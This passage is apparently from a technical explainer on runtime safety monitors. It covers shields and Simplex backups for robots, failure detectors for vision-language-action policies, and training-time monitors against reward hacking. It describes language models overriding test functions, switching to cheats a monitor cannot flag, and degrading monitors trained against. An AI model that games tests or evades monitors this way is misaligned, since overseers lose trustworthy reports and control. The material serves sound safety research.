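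The third premise fails for machines that cannot safely stop. A humanoid that loses power in mid-stride falls over, possibly onto someone, so the motor power protection that halted DrEureka's small quadruped would be a poor choice for a tall robot. An aircraft in flight can't stop. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes Auto GCAS, which keeps fighter aircraft from flying into the ground. Its fallback is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up.

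### Shielding

The arm's monitor reacts only after something has gone wrong. A shield instead blocks any action after which it could no longer guarantee safety. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before the edge, while nothing yet looks abnormal.

Engineers build a shield before the agent runs:

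1. They write the safety rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the tank never overflows" or "an open valve stays open for at least three seconds".
2. They write a rough model of the environment, which needs to cover only what matters for those rules and must allow for everything that could really happen.
3. An algorithm treats the two as a game. The environment makes the worst moves that the model allows, and the system chooses actions in response. The algorithm finds every state from which the system can avoid breaking a rule forever.
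4. When the agent runs, the shield permits any action that is certain to keep it within those states.

A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can check the agent's choice and replace it if that choice is unsafe. The second kind works with an already trained policy, which needs no information about the shield.

Alshiekh and colleagues computed a shield for a 100-litre hot water tank. Up to 1 litre a second flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres a second flow in when the valve is open. The valve has to stay in each position for at least three seconds, and the tank must never overflow or run dry. The shield blocks the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of the fastest inflow add 6 litres, enough to fill the tank from 94. The shield also keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because the tank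 can lose up to 3 litres before a closed valve can reopen. The game for this problem had 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

Alshiekh and colleagues proved that a shield built this way interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if some environment that fits the model could then force a violation. In a simulated driving task, an unshielded agent was still hitting walls at the end of training, while the shielded agent never crashed. The shielded agents performed at least as well as the unshielded ones in all the experiments.

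A shield could protect the cup in the spinning hand. Suppose the hand must never tilt by more than 0.5 radians, and the wrist brakes at the rate given above. A wrist at speed v turns v/20 radians before the next check and v²/120 more while braking. At full speed, the total is 0.6 radians, so the shield would block full speed even with the cup upright. It would limit the wrist to about 5.3 radians per second, and to less as the cup tilted. The shoulder could keep moving to the target as usual.

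The guarantee depends on the model of the environment. If the pipe into the tank actually delivered 3 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres could add 9 litres and make the tank overflow. Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of their approach is that somebody has to supply an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield that detects when an assumption about the environment has failed and automatically repairs its formal specification while the system runs. It can do this only after observing the failure, which may be too late to prevent an overflow.

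### The Simplex architecture

Simplex, an older design, switches to a backup controller instead of correcting single actions. Engineers first used it to test new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), and have since applied it to deep learning. It works as follows:

1. An advanced controller, which may be a trained policy that nobody has verified, normally runs the machine.
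2. A decision module repeatedly checks whether the machine is about to leave the region in which a simple backup controller can keep it safe.
3. If it is, the module switches to the backup while the backup can still cope.

In the traditional Simplex architecture, engineers certify the decision module and the backup controller in advance, as *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) explains. The advanced controller needs no certificate, so it can be a policy trained on a faulty generated reward.

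The hard part is deciding when to switch to the backup. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes a method for self-driving vehicles that computes all the positions the vehicle could soon reach as it drives. If any of these positions overlap with an obstacle, or with the positions another vehicle could reach, the backup takes over and steers to avoid a collision.

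Switching to the backup early is safe but makes less use of the better controller. A car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 40 metres to stop if it brakes at 5 metres per second squared. If engineers have certified the backup only for braking half as hard, it has to take control 80 metres before every obstacle, so in a town it would do most of the driving. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a system that has several backups and works out where each is safe under the current conditions. In tests, the system stayed safe despite injected faults and protected a robot whose main controller had learned by imitation.

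Two other versions relax the traditional requirements. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replaced the advance proof of the backup's safety with checks at run time, so even a neural network can serve as the backup. In their simulated groups of F-16 aircraft, the method provably prevented collisions although the controllers sometimes gave unsafe commands. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) allow the system to switch back to the advanced controller. They point out that in the traditional design the backup keeps control after a switch, so a single false alarm would permanently end the use of the advanced controller.

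### Detectors that learn to predict failure

Shields and Simplex need a definition of "unsafe" that a computer can check, which is hard to write for a robot that follows instructions like "put the mushroom on the plate". Many such robots are driven by vision-language-action models, policies that take in camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. Since 2025, researchers have built monitors for these models that learn from examples to recognise a failing run.

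*SAFE* (2025) describes one of the first runtime monitors to work across many tasks. It uses the policy's internal activations, which are the numbers inside the policy's network just before it produces a movement. A small second network, trained on past runs labelled as successes or failures, turns these activations into a failure score at each step. The alarm threshold comes from a separate set of successful runs. If future runs resemble those, at most a chosen fraction of successful runs will set off an alarm. This guarantee does not limit how many failures the monitor misses. After an alarm, the robot stops or a person takes over.

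The detector gave a random failed run a higher score than a random successful one 78 percent of the time on tasks it had not trained on, averaged over four simulated settings. Guessing would score 50 percent, and the best alternative scored 74 percent. In simulation, some alarms came before a person would have intervened. In the two example failures on a real robot, the alarm came after the robot had frozen or the object had slipped from its grip.

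Failed runs usually begin normally, so a detector trained on whole-run labels learns to classify the normal part as failure too. In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) therefore trained a detector to recognise when failure begins. They first generated rough labels from movement alone, treating frozen joints, large erratic motions and sudden changes of plan as signs of trouble. People then labelled the 15 percent of training runs the detector was least certain about.

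With the rough labels alone, the detector did worse than guessing on the policy π0, scoring about 31 percent on new tasks. π0 often fails by repeating the same unsuccessful grasp, which probably looks steadier than normal work. The human labels raised the score to 90.5 percent. But on another policy, OpenVLA, the same version of the detector scored 50.3 percent on new tasks, so it could not tell failed runs from successful ones. A monitor that works on one policy may therefore need retesting on another.

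Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, avoided the need for recorded failures. Their monitor sounds an alarm if the policy's activations are far from those on its training data, or if its successive plans keep contradicting each other. The policy plans several movements ahead, carries out the first few and plans again, so each new plan overlaps with the previous one. Because a single change of plan is normal, the monitor smooths the disagreement:

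new score = 0.9 × old score + 0.1 × latest disagreement.

Smoothing reduces false alarms but adds delay. If the disagreement jumps from zero to a steady level, the score takes seven updates to reach half that level. Seligmann and colleagues tested two policies on six real tasks and measured delay on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 is the start of the episode and 1 is its end or a missed failure. The delay ranged from 0.08 for stacking a block to 0.49 for a task with cups, where the monitor was also least accurate. The monitor added at most 3 milliseconds to each decision.

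#### How many failures they catch in time

The most useful figures for deployment come from Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*. They counted a detection only if the alarm came no later than the failure itself, and they set the threshold to meet two targets together, a maximum rate of false alarms and a minimum rate of timely detections. These are the average results in simulation, in percent:

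| Limit on false alarms | False alarms, familiar tasks | Caught in time, familiar tasks | False alarms, new tasks | Caught in time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5.3 | 39.2 | 9.8 | 27.1 |
| 20 | 10.4 | 58.1 | 15.5 | 37.0 |
| 30 | 15.2 | 68.2 | 24.5 | 50.6 |
| 50 | 31.1 | 84.5 | 59.2 | 77.6 |

On new tasks, the monitor missed most failures, or caught them too late, unless it also interrupted about a quarter of the successful episodes. These averages include only the cases in which the method could certify both targets at once, between 7 and 10 of the 14 at these limits. When false alarms were limited to 10 percent of successful episodes, it could not certify any. Refusing to give a threshold is better than giving one that doesn't work. With a nominal limit of 20 percent, two standard threshold-setting methods produced false alarms in 31 and 37 percent of successful episodes on new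 tasks.

Results on a real robot arm were worse. Averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40 percent, the monitor caught 48 percent of failures in time on familiar tasks and 26 percent on new ones. Flagging episodes at random as they began would have caught 20 percent. These figures are noisy because they come from only 399 runs of eight tasks.

Podolinsky and colleagues also had the monitor predict the type of failure, so that the intervention could fit it. In one demonstration, the monitor paused the robot when it was about to miss a mushroom, another system nudged the gripper towards the mushroom, and the policy then picked it up. The researchers did not measure how often such corrections succeed.

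#### Why a spinning wrist could pass

The policies in these studies mostly learned from human demonstrations, so their failures are mistakes. A reward hack is harder for this kind of monitor to detect because the policy has learned to do it reliably. If an arm spins its wrist at a constant speed, for example, its plans are always consistent. If it also spun throughout training, its activations look ordinary too, so both of VLA-FAIL's signals would stay low.

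A detector trained on runs labelled by the fitness function inherits that function's gaps, even though it is independent of the reward function. An arm that reaches its target with a spinning wrist passes the success test, so the detector would learn that a spinning wrist is a sign of success. A fixed limit on joint speed depends on neither function.

### The cost of false alarms

Even a very low error rate adds up when a monitor checks constantly. At 20 checks a second, the arm's monitor makes 72,000 checks an hour. If one check in 10,000 wrongly stops the arm, there will be a needless stop about every eight minutes. An operator might well respond by raising the limit or switching the monitor off. Keeping needless stops to one per eight-hour shift would require an error rate of no more than one in 576,000 checks.

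The same error rate affects only about 2 percent of 10-second episodes, far below any false-alarm rate in the table above. If every episode were going well, a monitor with a 15.5 percent false-alarm rate would stop the arm 56 times an hour.

Waiting half a second before acting is a simple protection against faulty readings, because the monitor stops the arm only after ten high readings in a row. If each reading had an independent 10 percent chance of being wrongly high, the chance of ten in a row would be one in 10 billion. The wait doesn't protect against a jammed sensor, which gives the same wrong reading every time. It also lets the wrist turn 3 radians before the monitor acts.

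False alarms also matter more when failures are rare. If a fraction p of episodes fail, the share of alarms that are real is

p × (detection rate) ÷ [p × (detection rate) + (1 − p) × (false-alarm rate)].

In Podolinsky and colleagues' main simulated dataset, 58 percent of episodes failed. With the rates for new tasks at the 20 percent limit, about three in four alarms would be real. A deployed robot would have to fail less often. If it failed in 5 percent of episodes, about one in nine alarms from the same monitor would be real.

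### Gentle movement and the wrong task

A monitor that checks only joint speeds and forces can't detect a policy that moves gently but does the wrong thing. If the arm glides to a point 20 cm left of its target and rests there, every joint speed is within its limit and no force is high.

Such failures were common in the same simulated dataset, where 37 percent of the failures came from acting on the wrong object and another 12 percent from taking the right object to the wrong place. A detector that reads the policy's activations might catch these, since the activations also reflect the instruction and the camera images. But Seligmann and colleagues warn that their detector can miss a policy that confidently ignores its instruction or stops, and they suggest adding a vision-language model to judge whether the robot is doing what it was told.

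The traffic policy that kept the self-driving cars parked on the slip road is an extreme case. A monitor that checked for speeding or collisions would not flag a parked car, and intervening by stopping the cars would change nothing because they were already stopped. A limit on each car's waiting time would catch the problem, but only if the designers had thought of waiting time.

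## Monitors used during training

The monitors described so far check a policy that has finished learning. A training-time monitor checks the attempts that a policy learns from, and its output changes what the policy learns. If that output alters the reward or ends an episode, the monitor becomes part of the reward function, and training raises the return from the original reward function and the monitor combined.

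### The arm that gains by being stopped

Suppose the arm is trained with the monitor that stopped it earlier. The monitor ends the episode, without a penalty, once a joint has stayed above 4 radians per second for 10 steps. Spinning both joints earns 0.7 per step, so the arm collects +7 before the episode ends. Reaching cleanly earns a total of −6 over the full 200 steps, so training favours spinning until the monitor stops the arm over doing the task.

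The speed bonus is only part of the cause. Without it, 10 steps at half a metre from the target would incur a total penalty of 5, compared with 10 for clean reaching. Constraints that cut off future reward can backfire in the same way.

Charging for each stop fixes this part of the problem. Any charge above 13 makes spinning both joints worse than clean reaching:

| Policy | Episode ends, no charge | Episode ends, charge of 50 |
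|---|---|---|
| Clean reaching | −6 | −6 |
| Spinning both joints | +7 | −43 |
| Reaching, wrist at 6 radians per second | +2.6 | −47.4 |
| Reaching, wrist at 4 radians per second | +74 | +74 |

The last policy never triggers the monitor. The policy earns 200 × 0.1 × 4 = 80 from moving its wrist, on top of the −6 for reaching, which is more than any other policy in the table earns, whatever the monitor's penalty. Training with this monitor therefore slows the wrist by a third but doesn't stop it.

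### Penalty, screening and confinement

Researchers have tried three ways of using a monitor's verdict. A penalty subtracts reward from each flagged attempt. Screening drops flagged attempts, so the policy learns nothing from them. Gradient confinement lets the policy learn from flagged attempts, but stores what it learns in a separate set of parameters that the developers delete before deployment. (The gradient is the direction in which training adjusts the parameters.)

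Take a language model that makes four attempts at a programming problem. Code that runs earns 0.5, and passing the tests earns 3 more. One attempt is correct, two are wrong, and one passes through a hack that the monitor flags. GRPO, a common training algorithm, compares each reward with the group's average and makes above-average attempts more likely. These are the differences from the average, leaving out a later rescaling step:

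| Attempt | No monitor | Penalty of 3 | Screening | Confinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.5 | +2.25 | +2 | +2, all trainable parameters |
| Each wrong attempt | −1.5 | −0.75 | −1 | −1, all trainable parameters |
| Flagged hack | +1.5 | −0.75 | Not used | +2, removable parameters only |

Without a monitor, training reinforces the hack as strongly as the correct answer. The penalty discourages the hack, while screening neither reinforces nor discourages it. With either method, a hack that the monitor misses counts as a correct answer.

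### Penalties and screening on a coding model

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) tested penalties and screening on Qwen3-4B, a small open language model from Alibaba. The model trained on medium and hard problems from the programming practice site LeetCode. The environment marks each answer by calling a function named run_tests, which the prompt mentions by name. The loophole is that an answer can define its own run_tests, which replaces the real one and can accept anything. Before training, the model tried this in 0.09 percent of answers.

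In a first round of experiments, from December 2025, each method had three training runs. With the loophole open and no monitor, the model found the hack within about 80 to 100 steps. In later evaluations, 79 percent of its answers were hacks, and another 14 percent were correct but also replaced the tests. When the model had trained without the loophole, almost none of its answers were hacks.

The best monitor used the real tests to identify hacks, so it was always right. It cut hacking to about zero with a penalty and to 0.9 percent with screening. Both resulting models were better at programming than one trained without the loophole, which surprised the researchers.

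Realistic monitors gave mixed results. One was a probe, a small classifier of the model's internal activations. Used as a penalty, it also cut hacking to zero, but hacking took over in one of the three screening runs. Another was a judge, a second language model (Claude Haiku 4.5) that read each answer. The judge's verdicts on hacks were right only about half the time during training, although it caught roughly 85 to 95 percent of them. Used as a penalty, the judge still gave some protection, but hacking took over in two of the three screening runs. With either method, the judge left the model worse at programming than the probe did.

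The round also included two artificial monitors, made by flipping the perfect monitor's labels at random until they were 90 or 70 percent accurate. Across all five monitors, hacking emerged in four of the 15 screening runs and one of the 15 penalty runs. But screening harmed programming less. At equal monitor accuracy, the screened models' solve rate was 2.3 percentage points higher, probably because wrongly penalising an answer discourages good code, while wrongly discarding it only wastes an attempt.

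The researchers compared these methods with inoculation prompting, in which they asked the model to hack during training and dropped the request afterwards. This gave modest protection. In some runs the model hacked little in evaluation, but in others it hacked almost as much as it would have with no defence.

#### How large a penalty has to be

The one penalty run that failed used the 90-percent-accurate monitor, and a short sum explains why. Let d be the share of hacks that the monitor flags, f the share of honest attempts it wrongly flags, c the penalty and s the chance that an honest attempt solves the problem. The average rewards are

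hack: 0.5 + 3 − dc

honest attempt: 0.5 + 3s − fc.

Honest work therefore pays better only if

c × (d − f) > 3 × (1 − s).

With d = 0.9, f = 0.1 and a penalty of 3, a hack earns an average reward of 0.8. An honest attempt averages 1.25 if the model solves 35 percent of problems, roughly its level when hacking usually breaks out. The two averages are equal at a solve rate of 20 percent, which is about the model's rate on these problems at the start of training. On a problem the model can't solve at all, an honest attempt averages only 0.2, so training still favours the hack. A penalty of 4 would give honest attempts the higher average even then, but it would also penalise wrongly flagged answers more.

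#### The second round

The full paper repeated the work with ten runs per method and twice as many training steps, and its results were much less encouraging. Most runs with a simple probe or judge penalty still ended in hacking. After training with the judge penalty, the model solved 12.7 percent of test problems, barely more than before training, and with the probe penalty it solved slightly fewer than before.

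The change in the probe's training data probably explains much of the difference. The first-round probe was trained on hacks from this same programming environment, while the standard probe in the second round was trained on other datasets. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on answers from three unmonitored runs, its penalty suppressed hacking again, both in repeats of those runs and in seven new ones. But this required first training models that hacked and labelling their answers.

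Training against a monitor can make that monitor, and sometimes others, less reliable, so its accuracy before training is a poor guide to how well it will work. The artificial monitors with 70 and 90 percent accuracy did as well as or better than real monitors that had scored the same or higher before training. Their errors were random, so the model had no pattern to learn from them. Four judges with similar accuracy before training also gave different results, and the more capable ones tended to do better. With GLM 5.1 as judge, the model solved 19.4 percent of test problems. Reasoning before answering helped one judge and hurt another.

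Light or infrequent penalties did not stop hacking. Stronger ones suppressed it more often, but 40 percent of runs collapsed into giving only wrong answers when the penalty had the heaviest weight and was proportional to the monitor's score. With the judge, screening worked no better than a penalty. It kept the probe reliable, though some hacking still got through.

Easier problems reduced hacking even without a monitor. When the model could solve 49 percent of the training problems at the start instead of 20 percent, hacking took over in 60 percent of unmonitored runs instead of all of them, and it took over about 70 steps later. The inequality above explains this only in part, because without a penalty a successful hack still earns a higher reward than an honest attempt does on average. Frequent honest successes seem to give training something else to reinforce before the model discovers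 the hack.

Wong and colleagues then applied these lessons to two other tasks. In one, the model answers medical questions and can earn partial reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. In the other, it writes biographies and can earn more by inventing facts. The redesigned methods flagged attempts more readily and used easier problems, together with either a stronger judge or screening in place of the probe's penalty. The table compares them with training without a monitor:

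| Task and monitor | Simple penalty | Redesigned method |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, probe | No reduction in hacking | Down 22.4 percentage points |
| Medical, judge | Some reduction | Down 23.2 points |
| Biography, probe | No reduction | Down 9 points |
| Biography, judge | No reduction | Down 86.2 points |

The biography probe caught 68 percent of the hacks in its own training data but only about 30 percent of those that emerged as the model learned. Wong and colleagues conclude that better monitoring can't replace careful design of the environment.

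### Confining what the model learns

A penalty makes the monitor's mistakes part of the reward. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, tried to avoid this with a method called GRAFT, which never changes the reward:

1. They freeze a language model and add two small sets of new neurons, a "retain" adapter and a "forget" adapter.
2. The model makes its attempts with both adapters switched on.
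3. An unflagged attempt updates both adapters. A flagged one updates only the forget adapter, at double strength, so that the overall push towards the behaviour stays the same.
4. Some training uses the retain adapter alone, usually in a separate environment without the loophole. This is called anchoring, and it keeps the model competent without the other adapter.
5. After training, the developers delete the forget adapter.

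The model gains nothing by avoiding the monitor, because a flagged hack earns the same reward as an unflagged one. Ideally, the forget adapter will also learn hacks that the monitor never flags. If the forget adapter already makes the model likely to hack, an unflagged hack should change the retain adapter little further.

In their main test, Ward and colleagues had Qwen3-8B play an arithmetic game in which it must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model returns both a solution and the code that checks it, and the researchers list three ways it can cheat. They built a monitor that caught every instance of one kind and none of the others. After preliminary training on examples, the model cheated in 4.7 percent of attempts.

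Penalising flagged attempts eliminated the kind of cheating that the monitor could detect, but the model then cheated in another way on about 26 percent of attempts. A developer who trusted the monitor would have thought this model was honest. GRAFT's model cheated on up to 38 percent of attempts while both adapters were on, and on 1.6 percent after one was deleted. Its solve rate was also about 16 percentage points higher than before reinforcement learning, on a version of the game that leaves no room for cheating. Deleting an adapter after training both on everything left cheating at about 22 percent, so GRAFT's lower rate depended on the confinement.

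GRAFT's lead depended on the conditions. When only half of the prompts allowed cheating, inoculation prompting did just as well. In six toy tasks with a much smaller model, GRAFT produced less hacking than penalties or screening, but the model often learned the intended task less well than it did with a penalty. Without anchoring, task performance fell to nearly zero in two of the six tasks. In a toy addition task, swapping which forms of hacking the monitor could detect raised GRAFT's hack rate from about zero to about 60 percent.

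Ward and colleagues also adapted the method to supervised training, in which a model imitates recorded examples. They gave Qwen3-32B recordings of agents doing programming tasks, half of them hacks, and labelled only a fifth of the hacks. When prompted to hack, the trained model hacked on none of 99 new tasks. The untrained model and a model trained on examples with every hack removed each hacked on roughly 30 percent. This was a single training run, and without the prompt, models trained with nearly every method hacked on fewer than about 5 percent of tasks.

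These experiments favour GRAFT in one respect, because Ward and colleagues deliberately chose tasks and monitors for which penalties fail. They didn't measure how often penalties fail in practice. Their reinforcement-learning monitors were simple rules rather than language-model judges.

The method needs at least some correctly flagged hacks. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* describes an attempt to avoid using labelled examples by setting up one adapter in advance to favour hacking. This approach suppressed about 63 percent of the hacking, less than methods that use labels.

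### A monitor prepared before the hacking starts

Wong and colleagues' best probe needed examples from models that already hacked. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) trained a monitor without such examples. They had a separate language model write text that showed one of three behaviours: carrying out an exploit, considering an exploit but rejecting it, or solving the problem honestly. They then ran these texts through GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, before it had learned to hack, and trained the monitor on its activations.

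The monitor uses a framework called Representational Effective Theory (RET). A small network condenses the activations so far into a short list of numbers and learns to predict the list at the next token (a word or part of a word). Training also makes the first number indicate whether the text is carrying out a hack. The monitor stays fixed after this training.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested the monitor on 553 answers from a later version of the model, which had learned to hack often through reinforcement learning. The monitor scored a randomly chosen hacking token higher than a randomly chosen honest one 99.5 percent of the time. It flagged every hacked answer and wrongly flagged 14 others, 10 of which contained reasoning about an exploit.

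They then repeated the reinforcement learning with the monitor in place. Flagged tokens lost reward, and heavily flagged answers also lost the reward for passing the tests. Hacking stayed near zero in all three runs, even over 720 steps, twice the original length. The models also solved more new problems honestly than either the untrained model or the models trained without a monitor.

An ordinary linear probe built from the same texts did about as well in training, so the texts probably mattered more than the new framework. The texts showed the same exploits that this environment allows, which may be why a probe penalty succeeded here and the standard one failed on Qwen3-4B. Cancelling the reward for passing the tests also removes most of the possible reward from a hack.

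In a further test, Ustaomeroglu and Qu added the monitor's score directly to the training objective, so that each update adjusted the model to lower that score. By step 720, the fixed monitors no longer flagged known hacks. With the ordinary reward penalty, the RET monitor still caught nearly all of them. The results come from one model in one environment, and somebody had to anticipate the exploits before writing the texts.

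*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) supports using penalties based on activations. A model playing a number game could win by looking in a forbidden file. Removing the flagged attempts didn't reliably prevent this, but penalties based on activations cut it to at most 0.4 percent. The model solved the game honestly more often when the monitor read a frozen copy of the original model (71 percent) than when it read the model in training (48 to 60 percent). Where the original monitor became less reliable, training a new probe restored detection.

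### From language models to generated robot rewards

All of these experiments trained language models, and none used a reward function written by another model. The same penalty calculation applies to the arm, but the penalty must be larger. A correct program gets as much reward as a hack, whereas the arm gets 120 more for reaching with its wrist spinning at full speed than for reaching cleanly. If a monitor flags 90 percent of spinning episodes and 10 percent of clean ones, the penalty per flagged episode must exceed 120 ÷ 0.8 = 150 to make clean reaching more rewarding. As with any hardcoded penalty, the size needed depends on the scale of the generated reward.

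Screening and confinement avoid the problem of scale, but they need some attempts without reward hacking to learn from. Under the original reward, the arm may soon spin its wrist in every episode, including those where it reaches the target. Screening would then leave nothing to learn from. Confinement would store both the reaching and the spinning in the removable parameters, so deleting those parameters would remove both. GRAFT failed in a similar way on a harder version of one toy task, where the model tried to hack on every prompt and so never learned to sort a list.

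Anchoring is supposed to prevent that loss. Ward and colleagues could use LeetCode as an anchor because it teaches programming without the arithmetic game's loophole. For the arm, the fault is in the reward itself, so the natural anchor would be the same task with a sound reward, but a team that had a sound reward wouldn't need the generated one.

Monitors that read activations may not work at all on ordinary robot policies. GPT-OSS-20B had learned much about code and cheating before anyone built the monitor, so its activations already differed between hacking and honest work. A small control network that starts from random weights has no such prior knowledge for a monitor to detect. A vision-language-action model might have some, because it begins with a model trained on images and text, but none of these studies tested one.

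A robot simulator reports every joint speed and contact force exactly, so a monitor built on these measurements makes no errors about the behaviour it measures. But its penalty is then effectively hardcoded and has the same gaps. To catch faults nobody listed, a team would need something like a visual judge. The difference between random and systematic errors matters most with such a judge, because if it consistently overrates one kind of movement, training tends to push the robot towards that movement.

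With generated rewards, designers can also keep the monitor out of the policy's reward. A search like Eureka's could train each policy on its candidate reward alone, run the monitor on the finished policy, and reject the candidate if the monitor raises an alarm. The search could also pass the monitor's result to the language model that writes the next reward, as happened with the warnings from Wang and colleagues' detector. No policy would then learn to exploit the monitor's mistakes, but the search would still favour rewards that produce hacking the monitor misses.

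That selection is much weaker than training a policy directly against the monitor, but the risk grows with the number of candidates, as it does in best-of-n sampling.
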